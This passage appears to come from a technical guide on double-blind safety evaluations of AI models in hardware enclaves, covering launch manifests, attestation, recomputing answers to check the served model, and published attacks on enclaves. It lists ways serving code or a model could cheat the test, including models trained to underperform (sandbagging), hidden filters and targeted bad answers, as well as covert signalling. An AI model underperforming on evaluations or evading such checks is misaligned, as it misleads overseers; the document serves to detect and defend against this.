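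The serving loader should erase its temporary private key before it starts the owner's untrusted code. This would make a relay attack through a leaked key much harder.

### When an overnight update stops the launch

Suppose the parties sign manifest 12 on Monday evening and plan to start the run at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. At 2 a.m., the company's automatic build system installs a Linux kernel security update in the serving VM's image, but nobody changes the manifest.

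On Tuesday morning the host starts the VMs. The guard and the evaluation VM match the manifest. The serving VM returns a genuine, fresh report from the right machine. On an Intel processor, the measurement of the VM's initial state also matches, because it doesn't cover the kernel, which loads later. But one of the four registers that record what loads afterwards doesn't match the manifest.

Neither the institute's verifier nor the company's signs a pass. The company caused the change, but its verifier can't distinguish an update from an attack. Neither key service releases anything, so the weights and prompts stay encrypted, and the parties lose a morning and some rental fees. The system should fail this way. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* lists withholding the key on any mismatch as a basic requirement for confidential AI.

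A hash gives no indication of how much changed, since a one-line repair alters it as completely as a back door would. The engineers can consult the boot log, which lists a hash for each component, to find that only the kernel differs. They then have two options:

- They can restore Monday's image, which the company should have kept. The launch can then go ahead under manifest 12.
- They can approve the new kernel. Both parties review the changes, rebuild the image, compare hashes and sign manifest 13, which differs from manifest 12 in its number, its dates and the serving VM's measurement.

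The second option is better if the update repairs a flaw that the owner's code could use to escape its sandbox. The parties must then revoke manifest 12, because the host still has the old image and both signatures remain valid until the manifest expires. Each key service can store the lowest manifest number it accepts and raise it to 13. Either party can do this alone, which is useful if one of them learns of a flaw at night.

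Under pressure to start, an engineer may be tempted to add the new hash without reviewing the change. The parties can avoid most such mornings by switching off automatic updates for measured images. Not every update affects the launch:

| What changes | What the parties have to do |
|---|---|
| The host's own operating system | Nothing, because it is outside the enclaves |
| Processor firmware, to a newer version | Nothing, if the manifest sets only a minimum |
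| The serving VM's kernel | Review the change and sign a new manifest |
| The owner's inference code | Sign a new manifest with the new payload hash |
| The guard | Repeat the review and tests, then sign a new manifest |

Revocation can't recall a key that a loader already has. Some systems therefore make the enclave renew its permission regularly and erase the key if it can't. In a double-blind run, renewal messages would need a connection into a sealed compartment, and their timing could carry information. For a run of about three and a half hours, the institute should require a fresh key release each time and not use renewals.

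### Four existing tools

Google's Confidential Space runs a container in a confidential VM, and Google's attestation service signs a token that identifies the container and the platform. Gonzalez and Kolga list five checks for the user: the token's signature and expiry date, the fingerprint of the key that signs for the session, that key's signature on the session, the platform's settings and the container's identity. They consider it impractical to rebuild every release of Oak Functions to learn its hash, so they accept any version from a registry where only Google's Oak team can publish. In a double-blind test, the parties should instead approve one exact version. A Google signature is weaker evidence when Google owns the model, as in the Gemini pilot.

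Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs groups of containers in confidential VMs. Its key broker, a server outside the VM, releases a decryption key after checking the VM's evidence. The institute and the company could each run a broker, which fits the rule that each party acts on its own check. But a broker enforces only its owner's policy, so the parties would still need a joint document. NVIDIA notes that the design doesn't protect network connections between applications, so the guard's encrypted links would be extra work.

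Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, comes closest to a launch manifest for several programs. Its manifest lists a hash for each group of containers, the expected AMD or Intel measurements and the minimum firmware version. Users first attest a program called the Coordinator, which checks every workload against the manifest before issuing it a certificate. Workloads recognise each other by these certificates, which solves the circular problem. Edgeless Systems confirms that no workload starts until someone has set a valid manifest.

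However, the documentation suggests that a single trusted key is enough to change Contrast's manifest, so the parties would have to add a rule that requires both parties' approval. Edgeless Systems instructs users to restart workloads after a change, because running ones keep their old certificates. Contrast also derives each workload's secrets from one master seed. According to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, the seed's holder can decrypt data protected by those secrets, so the parties shouldn't use those secrets for the prompts or weights. They should also check that their version fixes the relay flaw the company disclosed in July 2026.

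The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE presented in September 2026, is the only one of the four built around two signatures. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign a policy that names the weights, the permitted serving software and the required hardware evidence. In one demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key to the approved software and withheld the key when a single measurement changed, much as in the kernel example. The format also specifies renewals, as well as records for models derived from other models, which could help with fine-tuned versions.

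The evidence that the standard works on real hardware is thin. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 public tests pass, but these tests use invented certificates in place of a manufacturer's and skip the cryptographic checks of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but outsiders can't confirm this from the public tests. The tests also can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted its key, because both produce valid signatures.

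| Tool | Who decides on key release | What a double-blind run still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Confidential Space | The key's owner, relying on a token from Google | Independent verification if Google is a party |
| Confidential Containers' key broker | Whoever runs the broker | A joint manifest and protected links |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | The Coordinator, following one manifest | Approval by both parties, budgets and separate keys |
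| Weight Custody Manifest | The custodian's broker, following a policy with two signatures | Rules for the evaluator's secrets and public hardware tests |

None of them includes query budgets or the guard's message formats, so the institute and the company will have to write their own manifest. Each can run a Confidential Containers key broker and extend it to check that manifest. Before using real secrets, they should rehearse the launch on the rented servers with a public model and invented prompts. They should change one manifest value at a time, including the GPU firmware version and the expiry date, and confirm that both brokers refuse to release their keys each time.

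## Checking that the agreed model is being served

A successful launch proves that the agreed files reached the serving compartment, but not that the owner's secret code uses them as agreed. The score depends on the answers this code writes, and neither the sandbox nor the guard affects them. A company that wants its model to look safe could cheat in several ways, and some of the same faults could happen by accident.

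| What the serving code does | Effect on the test | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs other weights, hidden among its own files | The institute tests the wrong model | Recomputing some answers |
| Compresses the weights to fewer bits | The model may lose some ability | Recomputing several hundred tokens or more |
| Adds a filter or a hidden system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's prompt) | The model refuses more often | Recomputing some answers |
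| Recognises dangerous questions and answers them badly | Only the secret test gives a low score | Recomputing those particular answers |
| Runs the agreed weights, which the company trained to underperform | The model hides its ability | Fine-tuning, but none of the checks below |

### Committing to the weights

The company supplies the hash of the weights in the launch manifest shortly before the run, when it may already have prepared a tamer model for the test. It is more useful for the company to deposit a salted hash of the weights with an outside body on the day it releases the model, so that the loader can later check the file against that deposit. MIRI proposes a broader version for international agreements, in which developers deposit commitments to every training checkpoint with at least one independent body.

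The company has to commit to the exact file that its customers' servers load. If it trains in 16-bit numbers and serves customers an 8-bit version, a hash of the 16-bit file cannot identify the 8-bit one. The helpful-only version that the institute wants to test needs its own commitment, because its weights differ from the product's. At 2 GB per second, one processor core can hash the example's 1 TB in about eight minutes.

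The hash identifies the file that the loader passes to the owner's code, but that code may then ignore or change the file. Limiting the secret code to 1 GB would rule out a second large model, as well as the 1-billion-parameter adapter in the fine-tuning example, which takes 2 GB. It would still allow a vector that steers one layer of the model, which takes only 32 KB, or a system prompt, which takes even less.

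### Comparing answers with the public product

The institute can send the same harmless prompts to the company's public service and to the serving compartment, then compare the answers. For this test the company should load the ordinary customer version, since the helpful-only version is supposed to answer differently.

It is hard to tell similar models apart from their text alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their compressed versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test of the whole distribution of answers did better on large models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, it detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms.

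A model's choices of action may identify it better than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model situations where it must choose a tool, and compares the frequency of each choice with that of a trusted reference. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. It would suit an evaluation that includes agent tasks.

Dishonest code can pass either comparison by behaving well on harmless prompts. Cai and colleagues describe providers that recognise benchmark questions by exact match or by similarity, and send only those to the genuine model. The company has never seen the institute's secret prompts, so its code cannot match them word for word, but the code could easily detect that a prompt is about pathogens. Both comparisons are therefore mainly useful for catching mistakes, such as loading last month's release.

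### Recomputing answers with a reference implementation

A stronger check is to run the committed weights again in code the institute has read. This reference implementation can be slow and simple, so it does not need the company's secret kernels. It can run on the same GPUs after the main run ends, as a private grading model would, in a new VM that the launch manifest also lists.

The reference reveals the model's architecture to anyone who reads it. If the company objects, it could offer a supervised reading at its own offices. It could also redact the code and use the allow-list method, but that method shows only that the hidden parts cannot send data out. The hidden parts could still contain the same filter as the serving code, so a redacted reference would be weak evidence of honesty.

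Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, work out how to compare two such runs. A language model normally picks tokens partly at random, so two honest runs could give different answers. Their method removes this freedom by fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. It works like this:

1. The harness chooses a seed for each request, which needs one more field in the guard's message format. If the serving code could choose the seed, it could try several and return the tamest reply.
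2. For every token i in the vocabulary, the sampler adds random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to the model's logit ℓᵢ. It picks the token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ.
3. The reference reads the prompt and the finished reply, and computes which token it would have picked at each position. It always continues from the served text, so one early difference doesn't change everything after it.
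4. If the two tokens match, the position scores zero. Otherwise the score is the margin between them:

margin = (ℓᵣ + T · gᵣ) − (ℓₛ + T · gₛ)

Here r is the reference's token and s is the served token. A small margin means the two tokens were almost tied, so a rounding error could have changed the choice. A large margin needs another explanation, such as different weights or a hidden instruction.

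The reference should give the harness only a rounded average margin for each group of replies, because exact margins would reveal information about the logits. The company should also switch off speculative decoding for the run, because Karvonen and colleagues have not tested their method with it.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums into pieces in a way that depends on the chip, the software and the number of replies in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

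*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured the effect on honest runs of four smaller models with fixed seeds. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens did not match, and 41% to 87% of replies contained at least one mismatch. At those rates, each of the example's 2,000-token replies would contain 8 to 35 mismatches, so a rule requiring exact agreement would reject almost every honest reply.

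Exact agreement is possible under stricter conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from repeated runs after fixing the GPU type, the weights, the software, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few kernels that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on a CPU. Its results matched all the intermediate values that were checked in blocks of a small model.

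This helps less when the kernels are secret, because repeating the run with the owner's kernels would also reproduce any hidden filter. The reference uses different kernels, and *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs. The institute therefore needs to allow some tolerance when it compares the outputs.

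Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance from honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, and flag a batch of tokens only if it differs from the reference more than those runs do. In a double-blind test, the calibration runs should use only code that both parties have read. If they included the owner's kernels, the owner could widen the tolerance by making those kernels inaccurate on purpose. The owner should instead test its kernels on public prompts beforehand and correct them if they fall outside the tolerance. Even an honest owner's kernels may fail at first. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a standard open-source implementation differed from the reference about as much as a run with a compressed key-value cache.

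### How many tokens the check needs

The table shows how well the method separated faulty set-ups from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty set-up scores more suspicious than an honest batch, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
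|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | Over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Key-value cache compressed to 8 bits | 83.2% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

Reliably detecting the compressed cache with false alarms below 1% took closer to 10,000 tokens. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from two types of GPU. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough. The institute can match the GPUs but not the secret software, so its results should fall between these two cases.

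Ten thousand tokens is only five replies in the example, so a fault that affects every answer should show up quickly. However, nobody has published such rates for a model with a trillion parameters.

### When only some answers are wrong

Faults that affect a few answers require a larger sample. If the serving code alters a share p of the answers, and the reference checks k answers at random, the probability of checking at least one altered answer is

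1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The result hardly depends on the total number of answers, as long as that number is much larger than the sample.

The calculation assumes that the check detects every altered answer in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the probability falls to 78%. If each honest answer had a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance, 300 honest answers would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm across the whole sample at 1%, the tolerance must be wide enough that only 1 honest answer in 30,000 exceeds it.

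An evaluator that tests every new release has to control false alarms over many runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do this with a running score that starts at 1. Each reply with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by a number above 1, and every other reply lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Raising an alarm only when the score reaches 200 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one below 1%, however long the checks continue. This holds only while replies from the agreed model resemble those used for calibration, so the institute should calibrate on prompts similar to its secret ones.

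Random sampling often misses alterations aimed at a few prompts. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 prompts ask for the steps that matter most in making a weapon, and the serving code spoils just those answers. A random sample of 300 would include any of them only 26% of the time. The institute would have to check about 2,600 answers for a 95% chance of including one. If only one answer matters, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time.

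The institute knows which prompts matter, so it can check all the answers in its most dangerous categories and a random sample of the rest. The harness should choose the sample only after all the replies have arrived, so that the serving code can't use the agreed model just for the prompts that will be sampled.

Checking every reply may be practical. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model reads a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one. The plain version of the company's code would take about 14 hours to write the example's replies, so it could check them all in roughly three to five hours. When the test concerns biological weapons, the institute should check every reply.

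Even a full check could miss some alterations. Code that changed the output only where two tokens were nearly tied would look much like rounding error. If the company trained the weights to underperform, the reference would produce the same poor answers, and the check would find no mismatch.

### Whether customers get the same model

No check inside the enclave can show that the committed weights are the ones customers use, so evidence of that has to come from outside the enclave. A company could deposit the hash of a safer model on release day, submit that model for every evaluation and sell a different one. It could also change the product the day after the test.

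The institute can collect some replies by buying access under ordinary customer accounts and sending the public service harmless prompts. It then loads the replies into the enclave, where the reference scores them using the committed weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a scoring method that needs only the text of the replies. For each reply, the method adds up the surprisal (negative log probability) of each token under the claimed model, subtracts the total expected for text generated by that model, and divides by the standard deviation. A score above 3 is unusual.

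Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, which tend to shift all the scores together. API-TAIL corrects for this by finding the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 honest configurations. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

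The next table gives the chance of detecting a provider that secretly answers some requests with another model. All figures are for ordinary user settings. The researchers simulated the mixtures using real replies from the substitute models.

| Claimed model and substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 25% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
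| Gemma-4-31B-it, replaced by a cheaper sibling | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for the institute, because a company that wanted to deceive it would probably use two closely related versions of the same model. But the table covers only partial replacement. A company that never served the committed model would have to hide a difference in every reply.

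Commercial services also often hide the chain of thought, and the reference can't score an answer properly without the text before it. The institute should therefore send these requests with reasoning switched off, if the service allows it. An alarm would justify questioning the company, but not accusing it. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, two of the large differences probably came partly from an older conversation format.

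The company could provide stronger evidence by serving its customers from enclaves too. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a signed record that ties each output to its input and to a measurement of the model. If customers received such records, anyone could compare the model's hash with the one in the institute's report. Secret serving code could still ignore the weights, as it could in the test. Cai and colleagues also say that the main obstacle is persuading providers to adopt enclaves.

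For agreements between rival states, MIRI suggests putting devices on a data centre's network cables to record hashes of the real traffic. Inspectors would later pick records at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data for recomputation in a sealed environment. This would check what customers actually receive, but it would require guards and regular physical inspections. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, because an owner who cheated could blame a malfunction.

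A single institute is unlikely to get that kind of access. It can ask for the release-day commitment, test the public service at irregular intervals, and have an embedded evaluator compare the hash with the company's deployment records. In its report, the institute should state that it tested the committed weights, and separately describe the evidence that customers get the same weights.

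## Listing what each party must still trust

All these checks depend on things the parties can't verify themselves. For example, attestation relies on a signing key inside each processor, and neither the company nor the institute can open the chip to see whether someone has copied it. The table shows what each party could lose if a component fails, assuming the two-machine set-up recommended for the institute.

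| Component | What the owner could lose | What limits the owner's loss | What the evaluator could lose | What limits the evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor maker | The weights, if a stolen or false chip key passes attestation | A list of accepted chips, and a guarded room | The prompts, in the same way | The same, plus another maker's processor for the harness |
| GPU maker | The weights, because the GPU computes on unencrypted data | A guarded server connected only to the guard | The prompts already sent | Unsent prompts and scoring rules stay on the other machine |
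| Firmware | The weights, if the host exploits a flaw | Minimum versions, and a search for new flaws before each run | The prompts, in the same way | The same |
| Host | The weights, if its staff tamper with a server | Memory encryption and joint guarding | The prompts, through tampering or decoded signals | The same, plus fixed release times |
| Attestation service | The weights, if it approves the wrong software | The owner's own verifier | The prompts, in the same way | The evaluator's own verifier |
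| Guard | More model output than the budget allows | No network for the harness, and a short summary | Prompts, if the serving code can signal faster or attack the harness | No network for the serving code |
| Loader | The weights and the key to them | Both parties review and rebuild it | The prompts the serving code has received | The guard is still the only connection |
| The other side's code | Facts about the model, hidden in the summary | Query budgets and a fixed summary format | Prompts, or a truthful score | Restarts, the guard and recomputed answers |

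Some of these failures would happen together. The parties rely on attestation alone to know which guard and loader are running, so someone who can forge a report can replace both. According to Trask and colleagues, the processor's closed firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. But someone who can open a particular server can target one victim.

### Physical attacks since 2024

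Researchers have repeatedly broken enclave protection with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory.

| Attack | Published | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $50 | Access to protected memory, including writing to it on SGX | Out of scope |
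| WireTap | 2025 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Secrets in protected memory, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated machines | Out of scope |
| DDRop | 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Full control of VMs and forged reports on TDX, less on AMD | Out of scope |

The cost figures come from SecurityWeek for BadRAM and Battering RAM, Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) for WireTap, CyberInsider for TEE.fail, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The figures cover only equipment, and an attacker also needs skill and access to the server.

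TEE.fail also affects GPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers who discovered the attack used stolen processor keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any enclave protection. A company that relied on attestation from a machine compromised this way could send its weights to an unprotected GPU.

The newest of these attacks, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), uses a small circuit board that someone can install in minutes and that works at the memory's normal speed. The attacker must also control the server's software, as a dishonest host would.

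Chip makers cannot easily fix these weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and says that fixing this requires changing the processor. DDRop exploits a related weakness, the processor's inability to tell whether encrypted memory is current.

Intel and AMD had already excluded physical attacks from their security promises when these results appeared. Intel issued no vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position for its newer processors. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Arm also told the Battering RAM researchers that its enclaves don't cover physical access, according to Red Hot Cyber.

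Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advises anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the machine's owner physically protects it.

The list of chip identity numbers in the launch manifest prevents anyone from using keys stolen from other servers. But if someone has already extracted a key from a listed chip, guarding that server now won't help. The parties should therefore use new servers and watch them from delivery, or at least know who has had access to them.

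### Attacks that need no physical access

A malicious host can sometimes defeat an enclave through software alone. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked let a host read confidential VMs on AMD processors and forge their attestation, with a 100% success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for some processors based on its Zen 5 design. A similar attack, *Mior* (2026), let a malicious hypervisor read and change a VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News (2026) describes StackWarp, an attack that could recover a private key from an AMD confidential VM and run code in its kernel. AMD released processor updates to address StackWarp in July and October 2025.

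Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws the maker has fixed, as long as the reported version is accurate. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive the signing key for each firmware version. Anyone with the seed could compute the key for a newer version than the machine is running, so the parties should refuse Milan processors.

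Chipmakers sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates for a physical attack on its security processor, along with a status bit that marks machines with the fix, which the parties' verifiers should check.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a host inferred data from a confidential VM's memory accesses. Intel says software inside the VM can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, but the evaluator can't check whether the model owner's secret code does so.

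DDRop does more damage on Intel TDX, while Fabricked, Mior and the seed extraction affect AMD, so this record doesn't show that either maker is safer. This is another reason to use processors from different makers for the two machines.

### When the owner also holds the machine

In an enclave's threat model, the cloud provider is usually untrusted as operator of the hypervisor but trusted, as the physical host, not to attack the hardware (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). This compromise is reasonable if the provider has no interest in the data and would lose customers if its staff tampered with servers.

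In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the provider and the model owner. AVERI had to accept Google code it had not read and trust Google not to open the server, which Google owned and kept in its own building. Trask and colleagues are right that, in software, the party launching an enclave gains only the power to switch it off, but a party that also owns the building can reach the hardware.

*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than other places. Google's have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The same paper estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes. These measures keep strangers out and make it harder for a single employee to act alone. But the guards work for Google, so they offer little protection if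 Google itself decides to tamper with the hardware. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the pilot, and AVERI's main concern was accidental leakage, for which it matters much less who holds the hardware.

Moving the machine to the evaluator's building would reverse the problem, because the evaluator's staff could then attack the server holding the weights. The parties can instead rent space in a data centre that neither owns. Tampering would then require help from the data centre's operator, which has little to gain from the prompts. A government might still order the operator to cooperate, and the model owner might be one of the operator's largest customers, so the parties should check for both risks.

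Seals can show whether someone opened a server. Each party puts its own numbered seal on the case, photographs it, and checks the seal against the photograph before releasing any keys. A seal doesn't prevent tampering, and a party that finds it broken only after the run is too late to prevent a leak. MIRI considers seals and cameras a useful extra layer, but thinks they are unlikely in the near future to give full assurance against a highly capable attacker.

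Joint guarding covers the time between inspections. In the example, the question list takes 3.4 hours, the agent tasks about 7, and the recomputation up to 5. Allowing time for inspection and setup, each party keeps two people in the room for 24 hours. That adds up to 96 person-hours, which is modest for a test of prompts the institute can't replace.

The guards can also be a risk, because one of the owner's people could carry a receiver for signals that the serving code sends through power use, sound or radio waves. Everyone should leave electronic devices outside, and the power meter should be out of sight. Before anyone leaves, both sides should watch the system shut down the VMs and reset the GPUs.

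### Rival states with no chip maker in common

Guarding a room doesn't protect against an untrustworthy chip maker. Suppose the United States and China want to test each other's models. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and China could reasonably fear that the American government would order them to certify a fake enclave. Using both Intel and AMD processors wouldn't remove this fear. The United States would have the same objection to Chinese chips.

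MIRI's proposal for checking AI agreements assumes this worst case, in which each government works together with all its domestic companies. It treats every chip made abroad as untrusted, even after inspection. The network devices described earlier, which record hashes of a data centre's traffic, fit into a design in which neither side relies on the other's electronics:

1. Simple optical parts copy the traffic to the recording devices and control which way data can flow. They contain no logic, so both sides can inspect them.
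2. The recording devices send only hashes to the inspecting state. The data centre's owner gets a copy of everything they send and recomputes the hashes, so a hostile device can't hide other data among them.
3. Powerful but untrusted machines repeat the computations that the inspectors select, in a sealed environment with no outside network.
4. Small computers, each trusted only by the state that built it, check the work and control what comes out. A false result has to get past the other side's computer.
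5. Guards and sensors watch for hidden equipment and for suspicious radio or sound signals. The sensors can report only an alarm.

MIRI would replace the repeated computation with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Such a proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs.

The design relies on deterrence as well as prevention. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret should hold back if

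probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If cheating has a 20% chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter it. Deterrence works best against cheating that a state has to repeat. A state needs to steal a model's weights only once, and might value them more than it fears any penalty, so the sealed environment also has to prevent leaks.

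MIRI's system protects the secrets of the data centre's owner, but a double-blind test also has to protect the evaluator's prompts from the owner. The two states could adapt the idea by putting a GPU server in a jointly guarded room. Each state would bring its secrets on an encrypted disk, and data could leave only through two small computers, one from each state. These would release the summary only if both confirmed that it was in the agreed form. The GPUs could be compromised, but they would have no other connection to the outside.

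Hostile GPUs could still falsify the answers, so the states would have to recompute a sample of them on the other side's hardware, allowing for rounding differences. The server might also keep secrets in hidden storage, so neither state could remove it from the room. They could leave it sealed there for the next test or destroy it.

| | Enclaves | Design without mutually trusted chips |
|---|---|---|
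| Cost | About 3% of throughput with tuned software, plus a second machine | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1%, but no measurements |
| Maturity | Products on sale, and one trial with real secrets | A working draft that still needs testing in a laboratory |
| Time to set up | Available to rent now, but the guard needs building | Target of weeks or months, using existing parts |
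| Protection from the host's software | Good if the firmware is up to date | Doesn't depend on the host's software being honest |
| Protection from someone with physical access | Weak | Depends on guards, inspections and sealed rooms |
| Protection from a dishonest chip maker | None | The design's main purpose |

The overhead figures aren't directly comparable, because the enclave figure is lost speed and MIRI's is a target for extra equipment across a whole data centre. MIRI also acknowledges that its work is at an early stage, calling its threat model underdeveloped and asking security experts for help with it.

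Enclaves are the better choice for the company and the institute because both can probably trust Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and the equipment exists. They can add the guarded room to address the enclaves' main weakness. Two rival states shouldn't rely on enclaves, but no replacement is ready. The states could begin with a jointly guarded test of an older model whose theft would do little harm.

### Acceptance checklist

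Each party should go through this list on the day of the run and release its keys only if every check that applies to it passes. If a party accepts a failure, it should write down the reason and mention it in the published result.

| Who checks | What to check | Withhold the keys if |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Custody of the servers | Nobody can account for a period since delivery, or a seal doesn't match its photograph |
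| Both | Chip identity numbers | A chip isn't in the manifest, or is on the maker's revocation list downloaded that day |
| Both | Newly published attacks | An attack works on the exact processor or GPU and the set-up doesn't address it |
| Both | Firmware and settings | A version is too old, debugging is on, or an available integrity mode is off |
| Both | Attestation | The party's own verifier hasn't approved every VM and GPU |
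| Both | Guard, loaders and launcher | A hash differs from the party's own build |
| Both | Connections | A server runs a VM or has a network link that the manifest doesn't list |
| Both | Rehearsal | The system accepted a manifest with a deliberate error |
| Owner | Query budgets | The starting totals leave out earlier runs or cooperating evaluators |
| Owner | Harness and tools | Either can reach a network, or the summary has room for more than the agreed values |
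| Evaluator | Serving compartment | It can send anything except through the guard, or the leak test exceeded the agreed rate |
| Evaluator | Model under test | The weights don't match the hash deposited on release day, or the reference implementation isn't ready |
| Evaluator | Secret prompts | The loss of any one of them would be unacceptable |
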